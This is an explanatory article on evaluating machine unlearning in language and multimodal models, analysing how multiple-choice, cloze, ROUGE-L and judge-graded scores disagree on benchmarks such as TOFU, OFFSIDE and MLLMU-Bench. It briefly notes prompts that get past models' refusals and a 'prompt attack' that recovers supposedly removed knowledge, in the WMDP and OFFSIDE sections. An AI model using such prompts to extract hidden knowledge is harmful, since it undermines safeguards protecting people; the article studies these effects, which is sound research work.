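# Why unlearned models can still pick out facts they no longer state

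## Unlearning and the ways of testing for a forgotten fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some chosen piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work on it concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. Some of these models are multimodal, meaning they take images as well as text as input. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights, so developers can't simply look up a fact and delete it. Instead, they adjust the weights with further training and then question the model to find out whether the fact is gone. The result depends a good deal on the kind of question they ask.

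Suppose a developer trains a model on an invented fact, that the novelist Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste, and later tries to remove it. There are at least four ways to check whether the removal worked.

| Format | Prompt | What the prompt gives | What the model must supply | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | Where did Marta Oduya grow up? | Her name and the kind of fact | The city, in the model's own words | Near 0% |
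| Cloze test | Marta Oduya grew up in ____, a port in Italy. | The same, plus a sentence frame and a hint | The missing word | Near 0% |
| Multiple choice | Where did Marta Oduya grow up? A. Genoa B. Trieste C. Bari D. Naples | The city itself, among three rivals | A choice between four options | 25% |
| True/false | Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste. True or false? | The city itself, with no rivals | A verdict | 50% |

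The multiple-choice prompt includes the city that the cloze prompt leaves out, so the model has to supply less information. Choosing one of four equally likely options takes two bits and judging a statement true or false takes one, while naming one town out of a thousand plausible ones takes about ten. So a model could lose most of the information it needs to produce Trieste and still have enough to choose it over Genoa. Testers have to include false statements in true/false tests, because a model that answers "true" to everything gets every true statement right.

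### Why remove a fact, and what counts as success

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. If someone invokes that right after a company has trained a model on their data, deleting their database record does not change the model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Other researchers have tried to remove the Harry Potter books from models for copyright reasons. Another motive is removing misinformation, and *OFFSIDE* (2025) provides a benchmark, or standard test set, of transfer rumours about footballers.

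Unlearning can also target dangerous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove expertise that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They don't think training a model to refuse such questions is enough, because users find prompts that get past the refusal. If the model lacked the knowledge, those prompts couldn't extract it.

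Experimenters divide their questions into a forget set, whose answers the model should lose, and a retain set, whose answers it should keep. The ideal result is the model they would have had if the forget set had never been in the training data. They could get that model by training again from scratch on everything else, but unlearning is meant to avoid that expense. When someone does train such a model, it is called the retrained reference model.

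The formal definition follows the same idea. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for instance), so each procedure yields a spread of possible models. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, unlearning succeeds to the degree $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

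$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce identical spreads of models.

A successfully unlearned model should do as well on forget-set questions as a model that never saw the facts, which means getting some of them right. A model that had never seen a word about Marta Oduya would still pick Trieste from four options about a quarter of the time, and more often if the other options were implausible. It might also infer some facts about her from general knowledge. An unlearned model that scored 0% on four-option questions would still contain the answers, since avoiding the right option every time requires information about which one it is.

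Triantafillou and colleagues also argue that the definition covers only one of the two goals commonly called unlearning. That goal is to remove the influence of particular training examples, which they would rather call "untraining". The other is to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as bioweapons expertise. The forget set is then a sample of that much larger body, and the proper reference is a model that never trained on any of it.

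A reference model is practical to train when the facts are artificial. For *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and then fine-tuned existing models on them (trained them a little further). Because the facts exist nowhere else, fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the retained authors produces the reference model. The forget set can contain 2, 10 or 20 authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

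Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the reference model using a measure they call the truth ratio. For example, one of their fictitious authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, so "Romance" is a false answer to a question about her genre. The prompt contains the question but no answer options. They average the probabilities the model gives to several such false answers and divide by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true answer, adjusting throughout for length. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios across the forget set resemble the reference model's. The truth ratio is meant to catch a model that no longer produces the right answer but still favours it over wrong ones.

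When a model learned a fact during its original training on web text, retraining it without that fact is far too expensive, so researchers usually have no reference model for comparison.

### How the methods work

Every method here except representation steering builds on the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The developer shows the model a question $q$ and measures how improbable the model finds the right answer $a$, token by token:

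$$\ell = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

Fine-tuning lowers this number. In the running example, it makes "Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste" more probable after the question about where she grew up.

Gradient ascent (GA) raises the training loss on the forget set, which makes the old answer less likely without specifying a replacement. The loss has no upper limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero, so a long run damages the model generally. Maini and colleagues unlearned a model with a variant of GA and print one of its replies, which breaks down into "running running running".

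Adding a retain-set term limits the damage. Gradient difference minimises $-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$, where each $L$ is the average loss over that set, so training makes forget-set answers less likely and retain-set answers more likely. KL minimisation also uses gradient ascent on the forget set, but its retain-set term penalises the model for departing from its original predictions.

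Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the preferred answer and treats each forget-set answer as the rejected one. Let $r$ be the probability of that answer under the current model divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, which here is the model before unlearning. The loss is the average of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$, where the developer chooses $\beta$. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the multiplier falls to about 0.03 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, so the updates nearly stop. The loss also can't go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*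 (2025) attributes the method's stability to that lower bound.

Refusal training (IDK) pairs each forget-set question with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants, and fine-tunes on those pairs together with the retain set. Some benchmarks, including *OFFSIDE*, list it as "preference optimization". Its loss contains no term for the old answer, so "Trieste" becomes less likely after that question only because the refusal becomes more likely.

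Representation steering works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text, rather than on the output. RMU is the best-known version. As Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, training pushes the activations that forget-set text produces at one chosen layer towards a random vector, and keeps the activations for retain-set text where they were. A related method in *The WMDP Benchmark* uses a more meaningful target. Li and colleagues subtract the activations for "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, and push in the resulting direction.

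The benchmark's designers, more than the method, determine what text the training uses. In *TOFU* and *OFFSIDE*, gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and refusal training all work on free-form answers only, as does NPO in *OFFSIDE*. The designers of *OFFSIDE* generated its multiple-choice options separately, with GPT-4o, for testing. Neither benchmark uses multiple-choice questions in any unlearning step. Chew and colleagues include multiple-choice and fill-in items in their training data, while Li and colleagues use no questions for forgetting, only biology papers and documents from GitHub.

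### Scoring the answers

Multiple-choice accuracy, which multimodal benchmarks call classification accuracy, is the share of questions on which the right option gets the highest score. *OFFSIDE* defines the model's choice, leaving aside the image, as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a_i \in \mathcal{A}} P(a_i \mid Q, \mathcal{A}),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of four options. The set appears twice, once as the list to choose from and once as part of the prompt. Only the ranking counts. If unlearning makes "Trieste" a thousand times less likely and does the same to "Genoa", "Bari" and "Naples", accuracy stays put. Some researchers score the option's letter and others its full text, which can change the result. Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A to D gets the highest raw score. And since guessing earns 25%, raw accuracy needs a correction for chance before anyone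 sets it beside the other measures.

ROUGE-L compares a free-form answer with a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L recall divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. The reference "Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste" has six words. A model that replies "She grew up in the port of Trieste" matches four of them (grew, up, in, Trieste) and scores 4/6, or 0.67. "Marta Oduya grew up in Genoa" matches five and scores 0.83, even though the city is wrong. The one-word reply "Trieste" scores 0.17.

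So the score depends on phrasing at least as much as on fact. In *TOFU*, the language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had seen anything about the fictitious authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning on them. A sensible target for unlearning is therefore the reference model's score. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) treats scores far below that level as a sign that the model is producing nonsense. Definitions of the measure also vary. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) specifies recall in its main text but, in an appendix, the F1 score, which also penalises surplus words.

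For the fact score, Liu and colleagues give GPT-4o the question, the generated answer and the true answer, and have it grade the generated answer from 1 to 10 for factual correctness. In the graded examples included in their instructions, giving Rimini as a birthplace instead of Florence earns a 1, and mentioning a pet parrot but getting its name wrong earns a 5. A height of 175 cm earns a 9 against a true answer of 5 feet 7 because the instructions treat the two as the same, although they differ by about 5 cm. Human experts reviewed the grades on 100 questions and revised the instructions until they agreed with the results. The bottom band, 1 to 2, covers answers that are wrong, irrelevant or meaningless, so a confident false answer and gibberish fall in the same band. The rubric has no separate mark for declining to answer.

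Cloze tests usually require an exact match. For example, Liu and colleagues use the item "This person owns a pet [Blank] named Shelly" and accept only "turtle". After gradient ascent, one model filled the blank with "dogggggg". The test counts this answer as forgetting, though it could equally be a sign that the model is broken. Liu and colleagues note that unlearned models often fail to follow the fill-in instruction at all.

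The gap appears when these measures disagree about the same facts. After unlearning, a model may no longer state that Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste, and so get a low ROUGE-L and a fact score near the bottom of the scale, yet still pick Trieste from a printed list about as often as before. *OFFSIDE* calls this "prompt-induced retrieval", meaning that the knowledge is still in the weights and a prompt containing the answer brings it out. The rival explanation is that the measures have different floors and react to different kinds of damage, so one could fall sharply while another barely changed, whatever the model still had stored.

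## Football transfer rumours: the OFFSIDE benchmark

*OFFSIDE* shows the gap most clearly, and its reported figures allow a partial check of its conclusion that the rumours survive in the weights.

Newspapers and websites often link footballers with moves that never happen, and a model trained on such text may repeat the stories as fact. OFFSIDE tests whether unlearning can remove these rumours. The answer scored as correct for a question about a rumour is the rumour, so a model that scores well on those questions is repeating misinformation.

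### The design

OFFSIDE covers 80 players from 20 Premier League clubs. Its designers considered nearly 200 players and kept those for whom they could find enough material. They took facts and rumours from Transfermarkt, a website that tracks transfers and market values, and found matching photographs through Google after the 2025 summer transfer window closed. GPT-4 turned the material into question-answer pairs, and two football experts reviewed the images and text twice.

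Each player has eight images. Three show the player at different clubs, and their questions form the retain set. One is paired with a transfer rumour, and its questions form the forget set. Three are altered versions of the retain-set images and form the test set, which checks whether what the model learned carries over to a new picture. The last is paired with corrected information and forms the relearn set, which is used only after unlearning is over.

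There are 14 questions to an image. Six concern the transfer that goes with that image, such as the fee or the player's market value, and the designers call these private information. The other eight ask for shared information, such as name, nationality, height and date of birth, which is the same for every image of that player. With a text-only version of each question, the stated total is 15,680 records. (The count is a little odd. Fourteen questions on each of 640 images would make 8,960 before the text-only versions, whereas half of 15,680 is 7,840, which corresponds to seven images per player.)

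The models are two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model from Alibaba, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The designers first fine-tuned each one on both the forget and retain sets, so that it learned the rumours as well as the facts, and called the result the vanilla model. They then applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation, refusal training and NPO to this model. Methods that also use the retain set took three steps on it for every step on the forget set.

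Because unlearning methods work at different speeds, OFFSIDE let the length of the runs vary and accepted a result if the model still did well on MM-Bench, a general test of image understanding. This excludes models badly damaged by unlearning, but it also makes a method's forgetting score depend on when the designers stopped the run.

They ran three versions of the unlearning experiment:

- In complete unlearning, the method tries to break every link between the rumour image and its text, so all 14 questions count as things to forget.
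- In selective unlearning, which the results also call fine-grained, only the six private questions stay in the forget set. The eight shared ones move to the retain set.
- In text-only unlearning, the method trains on questions without images, and the designers then test the model both with and without images.

Each model gets three scores. For classification accuracy, GPT-4o writes three altered versions of the right answer, keeping the sentence pattern but changing the facts, and the model being tested chooses among the four. The designers built this task to test whether a model recalls a rumour when the prompt contains it. The generation score covers free answers and averages four measures of word overlap: ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 (shared single words), ROUGE-2 (shared pairs of neighbouring words) and BLEU (shared runs of up to four words). The fact score is again GPT-4o's grade from 1 to 10.

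### What happened to the rumours

The selective setting is the cleanest because its forget set contains only rumour questions. Before unlearning, the 3B model scored 60.8% for classification, 0.951 for generation and 8.74 for facts on the retain set. It had learned the rumours in the same training run. After unlearning, the scores were as follows.

| Method (3B, selective) | Forget: classification | Forget: generation | Forget: fact score | Retain: classification | Retain: generation | Retain: fact score |
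|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.2% | 0.518 | 5.30 | 60.8% | 0.709 | 7.52 |
| Gradient difference | 57.3% | 0.571 | 5.78 | 60.6% | 0.895 | 8.45 |
| KL minimisation | 58.4% | 0.725 | 5.20 | 61.2% | 0.921 | 8.67 |
| Refusal training | 59.6% | 0.412 | 2.85 | 63.7% | 0.841 | 7.97 |
| NPO | 58.9% | 0.648 | 5.65 | 58.9% | 0.874 | 8.24 |

Refusal training produces by far the worst free answers about the rumours, with a fact score more than two points below any of the other four methods, yet it picks the rumour from the list most often. Its lead in classification is too small to mean much, because with 480 questions (six for each of 80 players), chance alone moves a score near 60% by about two percentage points either way. But the classification scores don't reveal the large gap in free answers.

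The retain-set scores also fall, but by less. Gradient ascent lowers them most, cutting the generation score by a quarter and the fact score by 1.2 points. Refusal training lowers the fact score by about 0.8 points. All five models score within half a point of the vanilla model's 78.3% on MM-Bench, so general damage can't explain why their free-form answers about the rumours got so much worse.

*OFFSIDE* reports that, for complete unlearning, refusal training again does well on the generation and fact scores, but its classification accuracy stays close to the vanilla model's. Gradient ascent and NPO noticeably lower accuracy on the test and retain sets, while KL minimisation and refusal training preserve it better.

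OFFSIDE argues that when the prompt contains the rumour, "the model can still recognize and select the incorrect knowledge". On this account of prompt-induced retrieval, the classification task is a prompt attack, which uses the wording of the prompt to recover supposedly deleted knowledge. "Attack" is a strong word for this test, because whoever writes the options must already know the rumour.

Text-only unlearning did even worse. None of the methods removed the rumours when the question came with its picture. The designers infer that part of the knowledge sits in the layers that process images. That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that the training made the old answers less likely after a text question and didn't deal directly with text questions paired with a photograph, just as it didn't deal directly with multiple-choice questions.

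In a last experiment, the designers fine-tuned the models from complete unlearning on the relearn set, which corrects the rumours. Some of the old rumour answers came back, and the designers conclude that the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Their main example is the 7B model after KL minimisation, whose fact score on the forget set rose from a reported 0.57 to 4.55. The 0.57 is presumably a slip, since the scale starts at 1.

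### Is it leftover knowledge?

An accuracy of 60% means little without a retrained reference model's score on the same options. *OFFSIDE* defines such a model but doesn't report its score, and its results compare the unlearned models only with the vanilla model. The researchers may have had a retrained model, since the appendix describes the fixed reference model for NPO as fine-tuned on the retain set alone. But it also describes that model as trained on the entire dataset, so it's unclear which they used.

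In complete unlearning, the missing score is probably well above 25%. Eight of the 14 forget-set questions ask for shared facts, and the retain set teaches the same facts through three other pictures of the same player. A model that had never seen the rumour image would still know the player's height, provided it recognised the face. Suppose it answered those eight questions as well as the 3B vanilla model answers retain-set questions, and guessed at the other six. It would score

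$$\frac{8 \times 60.8\% + 6 \times 25\%}{14} \approx 45.5\%.$$

So an unlearned model could score in the mid-forties on this forget set without retaining any of the rumours. The players are also real people, so Qwen may have learned some details about them before fine-tuning.

Each rumour image also comes with a question about one "visual rumour", a false claim that appears in the picture itself. No method removed any of these rumours, and the models' answers to the questions about them averaged 9.8 out of 10 under GPT-based grading. The designers acknowledge that a pretrained model can infer such rumours directly from the image, so these scores don't show that the models failed to forget them.

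Selective unlearning avoids the problem with shared facts because its forget set contains only private questions, so the 57% to 60% there looks much more like leftover knowledge. But that interpretation needs checking against how the classification task behaves when the model definitely knows the answer.

On OFFSIDE's retain set, the 3B vanilla model gave nearly word-perfect free answers, with a generation score of 0.951, but chose the right multiple-choice option only 60.8% of the time. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew the answer to about 48% of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with its fact score of 8.74. Perhaps the altered options were too close to the truth for the model to tell them apart, or perhaps fine-tuning on free answers had made it bad at choosing from lists. Either way, a model that fully knows the facts scores only about 60% on the multiple-choice task,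 so its score can't fall much when it loses that knowledge.

The scores after relearning show the same thing more clearly. The first row below is a vanilla model trained on the relearn set without any unlearning first.

| 7B model, after relearning | Forget: classification | Forget: fact score | Retain: classification | Relearn: classification | Relearn: fact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 59.7% | 8.36 | 62.8% | 59.1% | 9.26 |
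| Gradient ascent | 57.5% | 8.49 | 59.4% | 55.9% | 9.22 |
| Gradient difference | 62.2% | 7.87 | 63.9% | 62.2% | 9.23 |
| KL minimisation | 63.8% | 4.55 | 66.7% | 62.1% | 9.19 |
| Refusal training | 64.7% | 8.23 | 65.9% | 65.0% | 9.22 |
| NPO | 59.3% | 7.95 | 59.9% | 55.6% | 9.21 |

The KL model gives far worse free answers about the rumours than the model that never went through unlearning, but it picks the rumour four points more often. Classification accuracy therefore does not measure how much of the rumour is left, because by that measure KL minimisation would have added to it.

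The accuracy seems to follow the model's general ability to handle this kind of question. Gradient difference, KL minimisation and refusal training all train on the retain set, and they end up above the first row on every set of questions, including the test set. Gradient ascent and NPO don't train on it, and they end up below the first row on every set. On the 3B model, all five methods lower the accuracy on all four sets. These shifts occur across all the question sets and have little to do with which facts a method tried to remove.

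The 3B model also shows the gap in reverse. After gradient difference and relearning, it scored 8.79 for facts on the relearn set, nearly the same as the 8.90 of the model without unlearning. Its classification accuracy on those same questions was 46.7%, against 55.2%. So here is a model that states a fact almost perfectly in its own words and then fails to pick it from four options more than half the time. Prompt-induced retrieval can't account for that, because the prompt contained the answer and it didn't help. (Two other rows for the 3B model, KL minimisation and NPO, agree to within a rounding error in all twelve columns. They are different methods that had quite different scores before relearning, at least in the selective setting, so I would not lean on either.)

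Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran the comparison that is missing here, but with a different model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and on MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues' set of fictitious people. They trained one group of models with the target facts and a matched group without them, then tested how well each measure told the groups apart. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.604 for classification accuracy, 0.870 for ROUGE-L and 0.910 for BLEU. The options in the two benchmarks differ, so the accuracy result doesn't transfer directly to the football rumours, but it shows that a multiple-choice score can reveal almost nothing about whether a model ever learned the facts.

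### Options made from the right answer

A low ceiling explains why classification accuracy doesn't fall much, but not why it is near 60% when guessing would give 25%. That higher accuracy depends partly on how GPT-4o made the wrong options.

Take an invented rumour that a striker will join Everton for £40 million on a four-year contract. Three altered versions might read:

- Everton, £45 million, four years
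- Fulham, £40 million, four years
- Everton, £40 million, five years

When the original rumour is listed with the altered versions, Everton appears in three of the four options, as do £40 million and four years, but only the original has all three. Someone who has never heard of the striker can therefore find the original by choosing the option with the most common details. The clue is weaker when the answer is a single number, such as a height, though the true value may still tend to fall in the middle of the altered ones.

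The benchmark's options may leak in this way, but *OFFSIDE* reports no test of this. An easy test would be to show the model only the four options, without the picture or the question, and see whether it scores above 25%.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether a model could pick the right answer to legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote new wrong options for 113 questions, and a second model checked that each was definitely wrong. Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right option 38.1% of the time, against 27.4% with the original options, which people had written. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Sonnet had written the wrong options itself, whereas in the football benchmark GPT-4o wrote the options and Qwen chose among them. The same work also tested wrong options taken from other questions. Choosing the ones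 most similar to the right answer reversed the bias instead of removing it. Wrong options that resemble the right answer could therefore push a model that sees only the options below the 25% chance rate as well as above it, so the direction for the football questions can't be assumed.

The better evidence that rumours survive unlearning comes from the relearning experiment, where the models answer without multiple-choice options. Its forget-set scores need correcting because the relearn set reteaches the eight shared facts, which make up much of the forget set. Even if the 7B model after refusal training scored a perfect 10 on all eight shared questions and on the visual rumour, it would still need about 5 out of 10 on each of the remaining five questions to reach its average of 8.23 over 14. Those five cover rumours that the relearn set does not contain, so a model that had lost them should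 score close to the bottom of the scale. Refusal training had only taught the model to decline, and a round of training on ordinary answers was apparently enough to undo that.

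## Fictitious people: how much of the gap comes from the scales

The footballers in OFFSIDE are real, so a model may have known things about them before fine-tuning. That problem doesn't arise with the 500 people Liu and colleagues invented for MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark for removing private data from multimodal models. The paper reports four measures for every method: multiple-choice accuracy, ROUGE-L, fact score and cloze accuracy. Because all four cover the same people, we can estimate how much of the gap comes from the scales.

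### The benchmark

Each invented person has a computer-generated face and a biography that GPT-4o wrote to fit it, including a birthplace, job, salary, home city, medical conditions, parents' occupations and a few fun facts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, on all 500 profiles to produce the vanilla models. The forget set holds 5%, 10% or 15% of the people, and the rest form the retain set. Another 153 profiles describe real celebrities. Neither the fine-tuning nor the unlearning uses them, so they show whether an unlearning method harms what the model learned in its original training.

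The samples are small. The benchmark's totals work out to ten multiple-choice questions, four free questions and four cloze items per image, so a 5% forget set of 25 people has about 250 multiple-choice questions and 100 free ones. With 250 questions, chance alone moves an accuracy near 50% by about three percentage points either way.

### Subtracting the floor

Gradient ascent on LLaVA, with the 5% forget set, gave these results on the people the model was supposed to forget.

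| Measure | Before | After | Raw fall | Floor | Fall above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.70% | 44.40% | 14% | 25% | 27% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.645 | 0.485 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Fact score | 6.78 | 3.38 | 50% | 1 | 59% |
| Cloze accuracy | 25.81% | 17.19% | 33% | 0 | 33% |

The raw drops in score look like prompt-induced retrieval. The fact score falls by half and multiple-choice accuracy by a seventh, as if the model could no longer state the facts but could still pick out most of them.

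The questions that Liu and colleagues print have four options, so only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing can reflect knowledge. That part fell 27%, from 26.70 points to 19.40. The fact score needs the same adjustment because its scale starts at 1. Measured from that minimum, it fell 59%, from 5.78 points to 2.38.

The correction is a standard one. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, defines chance-adjusted accuracy for questions with $K$ options as

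$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gets the same number by awarding one point for each right answer and deducting $1/(K-1)$ for each wrong one on questions with $K$ options. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, this score is the share of answers it knows. For LLaVA, that share falls from 35.6% to 25.9%. Cloze accuracy, which needs no correction for guessing, falls from 25.8% to 17.2%. Both tests therefore show a loss of nine or ten facts in every hundred, even though only the multiple-choice test shows the model the answer.

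On LLaVA, the correction has less effect on the comparison with the fact score. It narrows the gap between the two falls only from 36 percentage points to 32, because subtracting a floor makes both falls larger.

On Idefics2, the gap nearly disappears when the falls are measured above the floors. With the 5% forget set, gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy from 53.80% to 36.27% and its fact score from 6.22 to 2.90. These are raw falls of 33% and 53%, but above the floors they are 61% and 64%. The larger forget sets give almost the same result (57% and 60%, then 57% and 59%). The floors therefore account for nearly all of the raw gap, which would otherwise be taken as evidence that Idefics2 still recognised many facts it could no longer state.

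Even 25% is probably too low a floor. One question asks when an invented man was born and offers these dates:

- April 22, 1995
- September 12, 1991
- April 22, 1989
- October 23, 1989

The right answer, the third, is the only option that shares its day with one other option and its year with another, so someone who has never heard of the man could pick it out. The faces may also give clues, since GPT-4o wrote the biographies to match them. But some questions include "None of the above", and a model that has lost the fact might choose that and score below 25%.

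The choice of floor matters a good deal. If a model that had never seen the profiles scored 39% on LLaVA's forget set, gradient ascent would have removed about 57% of the accuracy above that level, close to the 59% for the fact score. Such a model might also score above 1 for its free answers, which would make the fact score's corrected fall larger too. The proper floor for every measure is the score of a retrained reference model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on the retain set alone, as NPO's fixed reference, but left it out of their results table.

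In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) compared a model trained on all the MLLMU-Bench profiles with one trained only on the retained ones. They required a gap of at least 0.15 between the two as evidence that the first model had memorised the forget set. With their training recipe the gap was 0.13, so they left the benchmark out of their main study. Before unlearning, LLaVA could fill in only about a quarter of the blanks, which also suggests that it learned the profiles poorly and had few of their facts to lose.

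### The people the model should still know

Gradient ascent also lowered LLaVA's fact score on the retain set, from 6.41 to 2.97. This 3.44-point drop was slightly larger than the 3.40-point drop on the forget set. For the real celebrities, the score fell from 5.47 to 3.42. The free answers about nearly everyone got worse, so the low score on the forget set is poor evidence that the method removed those particular facts.

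The printed replies show this damage. After gradient ascent, LLaVA answered "1000000" when asked about the favourite hobby of a woman in the retain set. After gradient difference, it was asked for the profession of a woman in the forget set and replied with a question about the person's name, followed by five question marks. Liu and colleagues label the second reply "unlearned", though the model may have lost the ability to answer properly. They suggest that unlearning disrupts a model's ability to follow instructions, and that this affects free answers and cloze items more than multiple choice.

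The next table extends the comparison to all three forget-set sizes and adds NPO, which is designed to do less damage. Each figure is the percentage of LLaVA's above-floor score that the method removed.

| Method and forget-set size | Accuracy: forget | Accuracy: retain | Fact score: forget | Fact score: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 5% | 27% | 33% | 59% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent, 10% | 22% | 22% | 54% | 47% |
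| Gradient ascent, 15% | 41% | 33% | 53% | 40% |
| NPO, 5% | 23% | 17% | 58% | 38% |
| NPO, 10% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 2% |
| NPO, 15% | 24% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(The retain-set accuracies in the 5% rows may be wrong. The published table gives 46.11% before unlearning and 39.09% after gradient ascent for both LLaVA and Idefics2, which looks like a copying slip. The rows for the larger forget sets have no such repeats.)

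Gradient ascent lowers the fact score more than it lowers accuracy, on both the forget set and the retain set. With the 10% forget set, the fact score drops 32 percentage points more than accuracy for the people the model should forget, and 25 points more for the people it should remember. Most of the gap therefore does not depend on which facts the method targeted.

A model that answers "1000000" may still have the woman's hobby stored somewhere, and a multiple-choice question about it may be easy enough for a damaged model to answer correctly. The retain-set results rule out only the narrower claim that gradient ascent selectively suppressed the model's ability to state the forget-set facts.

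Other experiments find the same kind of damage. Chen and colleagues ran gradient ascent on MLLMU-Bench with the 10% forget set and combined eight measures into a forgetting score, where higher means more forgetting. The gradient-ascent model scored 0.774 and their retrained reference model 0.696, so the unlearned model appeared to have less knowledge of these people than a model never trained on them. Its general usefulness score fell from 0.421 before unlearning to 0.066 after. *AIM* (2026) reports results for gradient ascent and NPO after only one pass through the data, because both tended to collapse quickly without a retain-set term.

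A sensible precaution is to set a minimum retain-set score before interpreting any forget-set score. Khan and colleagues required 70% retain-set accuracy when they tested 234 unlearned models on two general question-answering benchmarks. Among the 170 that passed, models with lower forget-set accuracy generally agreed more closely with the retrained reference model. Among those that failed, forget-set accuracy ranked the unlearning methods in the opposite order.

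NPO with the 10% forget set gives the strongest evidence in the table of a real gap. The fact score falls by 25% on the forget set and only 2% on the retain set, while accuracy barely changes on either. The model's free answers got worse mainly for the people it was meant to forget, but it could still choose the right options about them. Refusal training on real people and landmarks, which has little effect on the retain set, offers a cleaner comparison.

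But in the same NPO run, ROUGE-L falls by 13% on the forget set and 16% on the retain set, so by that measure the method didn't single out the forget set.

### Why ROUGE-L is a poor guide to truth

ROUGE-L can be high when an answer has the right sentence pattern but the wrong key fact. In MLLMU-Bench's graded examples, the answer that gives Rimini as a birthplace instead of Florence has the lowest possible fact score, but its ROUGE-L would be 0.86. A model that forgot every birthplace but still used the same sentence pattern could keep most of its ROUGE-L score.

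In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) found that ROUGE-L counted successful forgetting as failure in answers about TOFU's fictitious authors, because the wrong answers kept the format of the right ones. They had GPT-4o compare each answer with the true answer, several false ones and the retrained reference model's answer, and choose the one closest in meaning. They counted a fact as forgotten if GPT-4o didn't choose the true answer.

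ROUGE-L can also score correct answers too low. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, point out that it penalises synonyms, paraphrases and answers that are more general than the reference. Length also affects the score, according to *ReLearn* (2025), because ROUGE-L gives every token equal weight.

Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 answers and found poor agreement. Their alternative, a yes-or-no verdict from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people almost perfectly. However, the six human evaluators saw the model's verdict before deciding whether it was correct, which may have made them more likely to agree. The study also used a different judge and a simpler scale than MLLMU-Bench's 1-to-10 fact score does, so it supports the use of judge models in general more than it supports the benchmark's exact numbers.

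Because of these faults, the similar falls in LLaVA's ROUGE-L (25%) and corrected accuracy (27%) can't be compared directly. The ROUGE-L figure assumes a floor of zero. If the floor were instead 0.36, Llama-2-7B's score on TOFU before fine-tuning, gradient ascent would have removed 56% of the ROUGE-L score above it, close to the 59% for the fact score. The true floor may be quite different, since the models, questions and reference answers are not the same.

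ROUGE-L is nevertheless good at detecting whether a model has trained on the profiles, with an AUC of 0.870 in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Fine-tuning teaches a model the wording of the answers along with the facts, so high overlap suggests that it has seen those sentences. Lower overlap doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Yet *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses accuracy and ROUGE-L as its standard measures on this benchmark and treats lower forget-set scores on either as stronger removal.

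### Is multiple choice simply insensitive?

In an appendix to *POPS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that multiple-choice accuracy is the least sensitive measure of unlearning. Their model scored only 43.52% before unlearning, so its accuracy could fall only about 18 points before reaching chance. On this view, accuracy would fall only slightly even if the model had forgotten a good deal. Scores on free-answer and cloze questions have more room to fall, and a model can't answer those questions by eliminating options.

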